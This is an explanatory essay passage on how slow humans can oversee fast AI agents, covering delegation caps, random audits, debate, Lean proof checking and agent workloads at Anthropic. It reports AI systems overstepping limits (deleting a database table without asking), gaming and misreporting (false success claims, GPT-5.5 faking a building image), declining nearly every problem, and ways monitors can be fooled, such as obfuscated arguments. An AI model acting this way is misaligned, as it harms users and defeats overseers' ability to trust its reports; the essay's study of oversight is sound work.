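She can do better by announcing a spending limit and letting the system choose any amount up to it. Bengt Holmström, who began this line of research in the 1970s, showed that letting an agent choose from a fixed set of options is equivalent to asking for its information and promising in advance how to act on it. The promise matters because it removes the agent's gain from exaggerating. With a cap of $900, the system spends $100 too much in most weeks. It hits the cap only when the right amount is between $800 and $1,000, and $900 is then her best guess anyway.

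If the system wants $300 too much, the same reasoning gives a cap of $700. The table shows the typical size of her error under each arrangement, calculated so that large errors count for more:

| Arrangement | System wants $100 too much | System wants $300 too much |
|---|---|---|
| She always spends $500 | $289 | $289 |
| She reviews each request | $176 | $289 |
| The system spends what it likes | $100 | $300 |
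| The system spends what it likes up to the best cap | $93 | $232 |

When the bias is small, even a free hand beats reviewing every request. When the bias is $300, her reviews are useless because the system can't credibly tell her anything, and a free hand is the worst choice. The cap is best in both cases, and it rises as the two sides' preferences get closer. Once the system wants to spend at least $500 too much, she should ignore it and spend $500. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives general conditions under which a single permitted range is best, and these hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

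These figures assume that the system shades its requests. If it reported honestly, she could spend exactly the right amount by reviewing each request, though that would still take time. Whether today's AI systems do this shading probably depends on whether their training rewarded them for winning approval.

A human boss also finds it hard to keep such a promise, because she can always overrule her staff later. Alonso and Matouschek quote an earlier paper's description of delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned". The shop owner has an advantage over the boss because she can put the $900 limit into the system's payment settings and leave it alone. She needs to understand the limit only once, at her own speed, and it still applies while she is at lunch.

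Setting the range well is harder, because the human may not know the system's bias or how often each need will arise. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) shows that a single range is still the best choice along one dimension when the principal doesn't know the agent's preferences and wants to guard against the worst case.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the agent's greatest possible bias but not which circumstances are likely. If she must choose one fixed rule, she minimizes her worst-case loss by giving the agent complete freedom when the bias is at most half the range of possible needs, and none when it is larger. Partial limits do no better. She can improve on this by varying the limits at random. The paper's best rule always allows a low default, never allows amounts just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range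 whose boundaries vary. When the need is small, the agent would like to spend a little more than the default, but the next permitted amount is so much higher that it chooses the default. With a bias of half the range, this rule cuts the worst-case loss by about a third.

An owner can limit what an agent knows as well as what it does. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who decides which facts about patients to give an AI that predicts who needs treatment. More facts make a well-aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful. The paper's solution is to reveal the facts that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment and group the other patients together. The shop owner might similarly give the system the server logs but not the customers' addresses.

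### Spot checks and penalties

Limits on what an agent may do don't help with bad work inside those limits. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied a lender who must pay to check a borrower's books. The lender does best by asking for a fixed repayment and inspecting only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. The lender can then skip nearly all inspections, because a borrower who pays in full has nothing to gain by lying.

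An AI agent has the opposite incentive, because it would gain by reporting success when the work had failed. The owner therefore can't check only the reports of failure. Most of the agent's reports are of success, so she has to check a random sample of those too.

Random checks deter cheating if the chance of getting caught times the penalty is greater than the gain. A train passenger who dodges a $3 fare and risks a $60 fine will pay up if inspectors catch one dodger in 15, since the expected fine is $4. At one in 30 it is $2, and dodging pays. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) works out a similar condition for AI agents that must justify their proposals, and adds that a caught agent also loses what it hoped to gain. If the two justifications take equal effort to produce, misreporting doesn't pay when

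chance of detection × (gain + penalty) ≥ gain

A slow owner could therefore check only one report in twenty if the penalty were large enough. But the formula uses the chance that she detects a false report, which can be lower than the chance that she checks it. If she checks 10% of the reports and notices half of the false ones among them, her chance of detecting a false report is 5%. If she can't recognise false reports at all, no penalty will help, so it matters whether a slow person can check fast work.

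Heavier penalties can also lead the checker to inspect less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between an AI that solves problems and an auditor that decides whether to inspect the answers. Suppose a catch is worth 10 to the auditor, an inspection costs 1, and there is no extra penalty for a needless inspection. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the solver behaves well 90% of the time. Doubling the solver's stakes makes the auditor inspect half as often, and the solver behaves no better. Halving the cost of an inspection raises good behaviour to 95%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the two sides won't necessarily settle at this equilibrium, so the model is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

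The owner can avoid this trap by fixing the rate of checks beforehand, for instance with a program that sends her about one report in twenty, chosen at random. She then keeps checking even after months without finding anything wrong, when a person left to her own judgement would stop.

It is much less clear what the penalty would be, because an AI system has no wages to lose and a fine wouldn't deter it. Agarwal and colleagues treat the penalty as a training update that makes the punished behaviour less likely. In their main experiment, they trained two small AI agents, one to write code and the other to check it, while a third program kept adjusting the rewards for both. This reduced false claims in programming tasks by 52% compared with their best alternatives. It also avoided a common failure of training the code-writing agent alone, in which the agent learned to decline nearly every problem.

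Unlike a training update, a fine works as a threat. Many passengers buy tickets because they know about the inspectors, even though no inspector ever stops them. A training update changes behaviour only if somebody applies it, and it applies only to what the auditor caught. It could therefore teach a model to avoid getting caught rather than avoid the offence, which is one reason Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor too.

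The shop owner can't retrain her system. She can withdraw a permission or cancel her subscription, but only the company bears that loss. If enough customers did the same, the company would have a good reason to train its next model better. Penalties can therefore influence the company rather than the system, much as an airline passenger relies on the airline's fear of losing business.

### Does a cleverer agent cost more?

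The economist Robin Hanson thinks research on delegation gives little support to the fear of clever agents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he replied to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future where AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people gradually lose their influence. Hanson asked how large the "agency rents" would be, the extra rewards agents can take because others can't see everything they know and do. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely clever, yet the rents in these models still tend to be modest. Hanson expects losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so a principal who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much and still comes out ahead.

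He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that cleverer managers would leave the child better off rather than worse off.

Some agents have served a weak principal well, and others have replaced him. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him until 1661. Mazarin took a large agency rent, amassing one of the biggest private fortunes in France, but he left Louis a stronger crown. Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483. His uncle Richard, whom the royal council had made Protector, took the throne within three months, and Edward was never seen again. Both agents were able men, but Mazarin, a foreign-born cardinal, could hardly have become king himself, while Richard had a claim to the throne and faced nobody strong enough to stop him.

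AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made a similar point in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He argued that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's modest rents depend on institutions or rivals that can detect and punish abuse. Armstrong didn't think people could count on such checks with powerful AI.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, looked for models in which the principal is less capable than the agent. After consulting several specialists, they found only two in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Economists who study differences in reasoning ability usually model the principal as the better reasoner, for example as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes.

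Carlier and Davidson also pointed out that in almost all the models, the principal knows every action the agent could take, though she may not see which one it takes. The fear about very capable AI is that it will find an action nobody thought of, and a model that assumes this can't happen is no evidence that it won't. Some models do allow for such surprises, but Carlier and Davidson thought little could be learned from them, because the modeller has to put the harmful action in by hand and the harm then follows almost automatically.

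Hanson answered in the comments that anyone can dismiss any theory by saying its assumptions might be wrong. He argued that real employers are often unaware of what their staff could do, and that if this caused many failures that the standard models miss, economists would have had good reason to model it. He added that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions.

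Carlier and Davidson also reported that Christiano's scenario didn't need unusually large rents, because AI systems could accumulate ordinary ones until they had more influence than people. The models measure how much an agent takes from the principal, but not what it does with the money.

Hanson is right that cleverness alone needn't make an agent expensive, and he explains ordinary cases such as the advertising budget better. But his list of things that make delegation harder includes hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate, and both apply to a thousand copies of one AI model working faster than anyone can read. Carlier and Davidson are more convincing about very large gaps in ability, where the research provides little reassurance but also little evidence of disaster. Some of their readers thought it would be worth building new principal-agent models in which the principal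 is weaker.

### What the instructions leave out

All these methods depend on somebody being able to state what the agent should do, or at least recognise it afterwards. A contract to buy peas may not cover what happens if the peas are rotten. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that instructions to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, and describing even the foreseeable ones would take too long.

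People manage with incomplete contracts because they have help from outside the contract. If a dispute over the peas goes to court, a judge can work out what the parties would reasonably have agreed. Disputes usually don't get that far, because both sides know the customs of the trade and want to keep their reputations. If the shop owner asked a human administrator to fix the checkout page, the administrator would know not to delete a database table without asking, even though she never mentioned tables.

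In 2018, an AI system trained on a simple numerical reward had none of this. Today's systems have learned from a huge amount of human writing, including contracts, manuals and complaints, so they can fill many gaps sensibly. They still miss some that a person would find obvious. For example, an office temp given the same instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Philadelphia case would have known not to invent a witness to a murder.

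Courts and reputations also give people a reason to respect unwritten terms, but it is harder to give an AI model such a reason. A court can't summon a model, though it can hold the company that made or used it responsible. Contracts are also incomplete in Aghion and Tirole's theory. Nobody can describe the projects in advance, so the contract settles only who has the right to choose later. The shop owner keeps that right over everything her instructions leave out, but she can use it only if she learns of the gap in time.

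### An agent that asks

She would find out in time if the system stopped and asked her. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game with two choices on each side. At every step the agent either acts alone or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts it or oversees it. Her oversight has an effect only if the agent has asked:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
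|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts alone** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The human can allow, replace or stop it |

The model gives the principal no way to overrule an agent that acts alone, to represent cases where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. The shop owner is in roughly that position during lunch.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which she needn't worry. If the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, then the human doesn't lose by it. The proof relies on a shared score, called a potential, that tracks both sides' incentives. Whenever one side alone changes its behaviour, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the score. The human's payoff also has a separate part, which depends only on what the agent does. So when the agent switches from asking to acting alone:

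change in the agent's payoff = change in the score

change in the human's payoff = change in the score + change in her separate part

If the agent gains, the score has gone up. Overman and Bayati assume that the human's separate part doesn't fall when the agent asks less, which they call the ask-burden assumption. The human's payoff therefore can't fall.

The proof is sound, but the result depends mostly on its assumptions. The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, a congruence of 1 in Aghion and Tirole's terms, and then whatever helps one helps the other by definition. The ask-burden assumption also leaves out that people learn from the questions they are asked. An owner whose system asks her about tables will know more about her database next month and will give better instructions.

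Overman and Bayati also bound the human's loss when the two sides' rewards differ slightly. If each side's reward departs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight both sides give to the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 400κ. The true loss may be much smaller, but small differences can add up over a long task.

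The researchers first tested the idea on a grid where a simulated agent had learned an efficient route before they put lava across it. The agent's original route stayed fixed, and a second layer learned when to ask the simulated human, who didn't know the way and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. At the start, about 15% of runs ended in a violation. Within 2,500 rounds of training, none did, and both sides had cut their interventions from about half of the steps to 28%. This is encouraging for a slow person because the overseer kept the agent out of the lava despite knowing much less about the task.

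A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services for a user who gives incomplete instructions. One user, for example, asks it to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. After training, the assistant asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. The overseer stepped in at 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

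However, the human was played by a language model that was never tired or absent, and Overman and Bayati say that tests with real people are still to come. They had also marked the risky steps beforehand and penalised violations there during training, and their setup made the outcome safe whenever the agent asked and the overseer responded. The shop owner's system had no such marks to learn from. It deleted the table because the table looked unused, and an agent has no reason to ask about a step it doesn't recognise as risky.

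## Can a slow person check work that was done too fast to watch?

If an AI system deletes a database table without asking, a shop owner can still catch the mistake by checking the work afterwards. She can't read everything the system wrote while she was at lunch, but checking an answer often takes far less effort than finding it.

### Finding and checking

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes 24 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, using as much computing as one processor core could do in about 2,700 years. A computer can multiply the two 125-digit factors in a tiny fraction of a second. A person could do the long multiplication with a pencil in about 22 hours, plus the adding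 up, at five seconds for each of the 15,625 single-digit products.

The person with the pencil doesn't need to trust the computer or know how it found the factors. This works only because multiplying the factors shows whether the answer is right. If the shop owner's system reports that it looked for security holes and found none, she has no similar way to check the answer. She can repeat the search or accept the report unchecked.

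### A tiny checker for a huge computation

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, proved that a computer can produce easily checked evidence for any long computation, provided somebody has specified the task exactly. The checking time grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. The base-2 logarithm is about 20 for a million steps and 40 for a trillion. The checker is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly and build into hardware. Babai and colleagues wrote that with it, "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers run unreliable software.

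Reading a small part of a long text is usually a bad way to find a mistake. One false step can ruin a million-line proof, and someone who reads ten lines at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing it. The 1991 method avoids this problem by making the computer rewrite its work so that any mistake spreads through the whole text.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose the system adds up three orders and gets the third total wrong by one, writing 36 instead of 35. The first three columns below are the real orders. In each row, the system then finds the simplest curve through those three figures (a straight line or a parabola) and continues it for seven more columns:

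| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Delivery | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total, as reported | 15 | 25 | 36 | 48 | 61 | 75 | 90 | 106 | 123 | 141 |
| Total minus price and delivery | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

If the owner checks one of the three real orders at random, she finds the mistake one time in three. If she checks one of the ten columns instead, she finds it eight times in ten, because the wrong total also changes most of the other entries in its row. Two different parabolas meet at no more than two points, so the sums can come out right in at most two columns, however long the table is. With 1,000 columns, a single check would find the mistake at least 998 times in 1,000. A thousand orders would need more complicated curves, but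 in a table of a million columns the sums could still come out right in at most 999.

A dishonest system might write 36 in the third column and continue the row as if it had written 35. The row would then no longer follow a single curve, so the checker also tests whether random groups of figures fit a single curve. The checker could easily miss one bad figure in a long row, but that would do little harm, because the other figures determine the correct one.

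Babai and colleagues extended this approach from sums to whole computations. They turned the record of a computation into a coloured network in which any error puts two colours next to each other that aren't allowed to be neighbours. They then turned these colouring rules into equations that a checker can test at random points. By 1992 other researchers had shown that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits of such a proof, however long the proof is.

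The computer has to do extra work to rewrite its record. A record of *t* steps grows to about *t*^(1+ε), where ε is a small number the designer chooses. With ε at 0.1, a record of a trillion steps becomes about 16 times longer. A smaller ε keeps the record shorter but makes the check slower.

The exact specification is the harder requirement to meet. Even the statement of the task has to be in a code that makes small changes detectable, because a checker that reads so little could otherwise accept a correct proof of a slightly different claim. Babai and colleagues also admit that their method checks the computation the user specified, which may be a poor way of getting what the user wants. For example, a user who wants to know whether a number has factors might ask for a factor as proof. Finding one can be extremely hard, although quick tests can reveal whether a number has factors without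 finding any.

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes a related method, in which a server runs a computation and then convinces a client of the result by exchanging messages with it. The client's effort grows only slightly faster than the length of the input. Here too, the client must specify the computation exactly. The shop owner's one-line instruction doesn't define success precisely enough for any of these checkers.

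### What mathematicians still have to read

Mathematicians can state exactly what they want, and in 2026 AI systems began producing proofs faster than people could read them. Mathematicians check many of these proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code. A small program called the kernel tests every step against the rules of logic. It goes through the whole proof instead of using the 1991 shortcut, but a computer can do that quickly.

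Earlier, mathematicians had to rely on referees. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said it was 99% certain that the proof was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*. Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

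On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People were much slower to review them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty papers in his field, and another mathematician was overwhelmed just going through the list of abstracts (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

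OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it. The company also revised fourteen more and said its own audit had found the problems (Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did (Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, but three papers with one shared mistake are a small sample.

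Buzzard's blog, Xena, warns readers not to accept AI-written Lean code without further tests. Xataka sums up those tests as four questions: is the statement the right one, does the code run, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a fault in Lean? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but a person has to answer the first.

Lean code can be correct and still prove something other than the paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, according to a passage from Buzzard's blog that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main results, but someone who saw only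 that the code had passed could have assumed it did.

Definitions can mislead in the same way. For example, Lean's standard subtraction of natural numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A reader who doesn't know this may misread a formal statement. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) described the aim as reducing a long AI-written proof to a small piece of code, containing the theorem's statement and definitions, that people can check by hand.

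This worked for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

The statement people had to check is one line long, and neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the necessary definitions and a statement of the hypothesis were added to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. In the same project, Loeffler and Stoll proved a theorem about primes known since the 1830s. This is a good test of the definitions, because a wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail.

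The day after Alpöge's announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). They used several independently written checkers, one of which took 28 minutes. They also ran the checks on a stripped-down copy of the proof, in case the original code contained anything malicious.

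They had good reason to use more than one checker. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar produced it with the help of AI and published it in July 2026, and it passed because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers released a fix within an hour. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

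In the Riemann proof, slow people controlled a much faster machine. They set the target in advance, at their own pace, and programs independent of Claude checked whether it had reached the target. If the proof had been ten times longer, the checkers would have needed more computer time, but people would still have had only one line to read. The case was easy in one respect, because a false proof does no damage while people wait for a check, whereas the deleted table was gone before anyone could check anything.

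Mathematicians have more control over what they accept than over what they understand. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. People who checked the proof learned that the hypothesis was true but not why.

AI has also made it much easier to rewrite proofs in a checkable form. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and 17 more, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify the solution (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Anthropic's model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 129 pages in its original form, into 13 million lines of Lean code in 11 days, with only occasional guidance from people (TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of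 code*). Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers.

Some mathematicians already wait for a proof to be checked before they publish it. Tristan Buckmaster released three results on fluid equations in September but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished (Computational Complexity (2026)).

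### Judging arguments without a specification

Most work has no one-line statement of success that a kernel could check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one.

Suppose one system defends deleting the table as safe, and its opponent cites a log line showing that the shop's tax report used that table in January. The owner can check that line without reading the whole log. A debate can also narrow down a large claim. If one side splits the disputed claim into ten parts each round, and the other rejects one part as false, six rounds are enough to get from a million steps to a single step that a slow person can judge.

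A dishonest debater can defeat this by splitting up the claim so that nobody can find the false part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, with an example about prime numbers. In a simple version, a dishonest debater claims that a 250-digit number is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claims separately that each range contains none. The honest debater can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so it knows that at least one of the thousand claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to find out which. If it guesses, it will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

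Here the honest debater could show the judge the result of the quick test. There may be no such test for an argument that a bridge design is safe or that a business plan will work.

In the 2025 paper, the opponent, now called the estimator, gives each claim a probability and no longer has to find the false one. In the example, an honest estimator could give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't show that any one estimate is wrong. But together the estimates imply that about one claim in the thousand is false, and the argument needs all of them to be true. The honest estimator can therefore win with about as much computing power as the dishonest debater.

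The guarantee covers only arguments that the paper calls stable, whose conclusions survive small errors in the estimates. An honest argument with a thousand steps that all have to hold may not qualify, because an estimator could cast doubt on it with the same 99.9%. The result is progress against one kind of cheating, but it's a theorem about idealised debaters and doesn't establish how well a tired shop owner would judge the last step.

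### How well weaker judges do

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play both the overseer and the overseen in four games to measure how oversight depends on the gap in ability between them. The games were Debate, Mafia (a party game in which players try to spot the liars), Backdoor Code (in which the overseer looks for a hidden weakness in a program), and Wargames.

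The method borrows Elo ratings from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Every model has one rating for general ability and separate ratings for how well it oversees or evades oversight in each game. As a model's general ability rises, its rating in a game stays flat at first because the model can't play, then climbs, and levels off when more ability no longer helps.

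Engels then asked whether a chain of overseers could cover a large gap, with each model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps that each work 90% of the time works only 66% of the time. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Across a gap of 400 points, the calculated chance of success with the best number of steps was about 52% in Debate, 14% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and 9% in Wargames, and it was lower for larger gaps.

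These figures are discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on such a chain, but Debate did far better than the other games, so the design of the check matters a great deal. The figures aren't direct evidence about slow people, because they compare models by ability rather than thinking time, and a slow person may have excellent judgement and lack only time.

Experiments with human judges are more hopeful, but also mixed. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024), people judged debates about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges were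 right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It tested simple methods of oversight on people who knew that the AI was usually right, and found no overall advantage, although seeing arguments for both answers did help when the AI was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. The paper also reanalysed earlier, more positive results and concluded that the human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. If that is right, the judges' advantage will shrink as models learn more.

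### What experts catch by hand

Expert graders still find faults that automatic tests miss. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and web apps. People at the Center for AI Safety compare an AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. By mid-2026 the best model had matched or beaten the professional on 16.1% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best model eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

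The team also tried AI judges, which would have been much cheaper. The judges ranked the models in the right order but gave scores that were far too high, nearly three times too high for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model of the building was flawed. To catch this, a grader had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry. According to the Center, AI agents are worst at this kind of hands-on work, so an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the AI worker it is judging.

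The human graders could compare each AI's attempt with a professional's finished work. Someone who delegates a task because they can't do it themselves usually has no such reference, and even experts may stop reading closely when there is too much to review. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* also finds that the remaining weaknesses of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 are harder to describe because they no longer come down to simple errors.

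### What a check costs

Checking takes little effort when somebody can state a condition that a program can test without relying on the agent's account. Even messy work often has parts that can be checked this way. The shop owner couldn't write a full specification of a healthy database, but she could require every table that existed before lunch to exist afterwards. A program could test this in a second, and the test would have caught the deletion. She could also require the checkout page to load within two seconds. But each condition covers only what she thought of, and the system could meet the loading time requirement by removing features that her customers use.

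Some work takes about as much effort to check properly as to do. If an agent reports that nobody has studied a question before, the only way to confirm it is to search again. Sampling can save effort when mistakes are common. If 10 of a report's 200 citations are wrong, someone who checks 20 at random will find at least one bad citation about two times in three. Sampling is much worse at finding a single serious mistake. If one of an agent's 400 steps deletes a table, someone who checks 20 steps at random will find it only one time in 20. Penalties can make random checks a better deterrent against false reports, but they don't make a rare, honest mistake any easier to find.

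Sometimes nobody knows what to check to tell whether a model made the best choice. One Useful Thing asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of its author's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. In 20 minutes a month, the author could compare a few entries with the source agendas, and after a year the author can see whether the business has earned $20,000. But no amount of reading would show whether one of the other 21 ideas would have been better.

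## What happens when people direct many fast agents at work?

The shop owner looks after one AI system, but staff at Anthropic often have several agents running at once. In October 2026 the company published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of how this has affected their jobs. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the company, wrote the study with two people from outside it. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, they are Nathan Wilmers, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Regina Catipon, a data scientist at the software company Atlassian. The study draws on logs of AI use, employment records, calendars, surveys and interviews with 17 employees.

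### Six agent hours for each human hour

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents, including those that run on their own, worked more hours than its employees for the first time. By August, the interactive agents alone, which employees direct, were working six hours for each hour worked by the people using them, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. In the research groups the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

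In interactive sessions, Claude spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer a question, approve something or give the next instruction. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's description of the job. People face an oversight bottleneck when their attention, rather than machine capacity, limits how much work they can direct or check.

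Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their interactive agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Financial Express and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, give these figures:

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
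| Sales | 35 | 88% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The engineers could not keep up with 424 hours of reading a week even if they never slept, because a week has only 168 hours. But one agent writing non-stop at the speed of Fable 5.2 could produce that much text, about 6.4 million words, in a day. At six agent hours per human hour, an employee's agents work about 240 hours a week, so they probably spend most of that time on something other than writing for people, such as running programs.

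Employees have started building systems to manage their agents, which the study calls meta-work. Hochstein mentions performance reviews for agents, agents that check each other's output, and an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. People also spent more time with each other, and the median employee's meeting hours rose by 20% in a year.

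The six-to-one ratio is less impressive than it sounds. According to Diario TI, the researchers assumed that employees work 40 hours a week. If they work 60, the ratio falls to four to one. The researchers counted agent hours by adding up the running time of every agent and subagent, including time spent using tools but not waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent that spends three hours running slow tests therefore logs three hours, and ten subagents working side by side for an hour log ten, whether or not the work is useful.

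The agents' idle time may not matter either, just as it doesn't matter that a dishwasher sits idle for most of the day. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business.

Anthropic is also an unusual employer. It makes the agents, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and one employee told the researchers about an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. The researchers warn against generalising from Anthropic.

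A survey of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia provides some evidence of the same bottleneck elsewhere. *AI is cutting hours of office work* (Christopher) reports that respondents estimated AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again. About 41% sometimes delivered AI-generated work that they couldn't have explained if asked. The hours are only a rough guide, because people are not very good at estimating how they spend their time and the institute behind the survey has a sponsor that sells workplace AI.

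### The number of agents one person can run

Suppose an agent works for ten minutes on its own and then needs two minutes of a person's time, to look at the result and give the next instruction. During the ten minutes, the person can direct five other agents. Researchers who study people in charge of several robots call the resulting number fan-out:

number of agents = (time an agent works unattended ÷ time it takes to direct) + 1

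If an agent works for ten minutes between instructions and each instruction takes a person two minutes, that person can keep 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 agents busy. A seventh would add nothing, because the person has no time left to direct it. With 25 agents, each would work for ten minutes and then wait forty for its next instruction, so together they would get no more done than six.

Those 25 agents would be idle 80% of the time, the same share as at Anthropic. But a single agent would also be idle that much if its user kept going to meetings, so we can't tell from that figure whether employees run too many agents.

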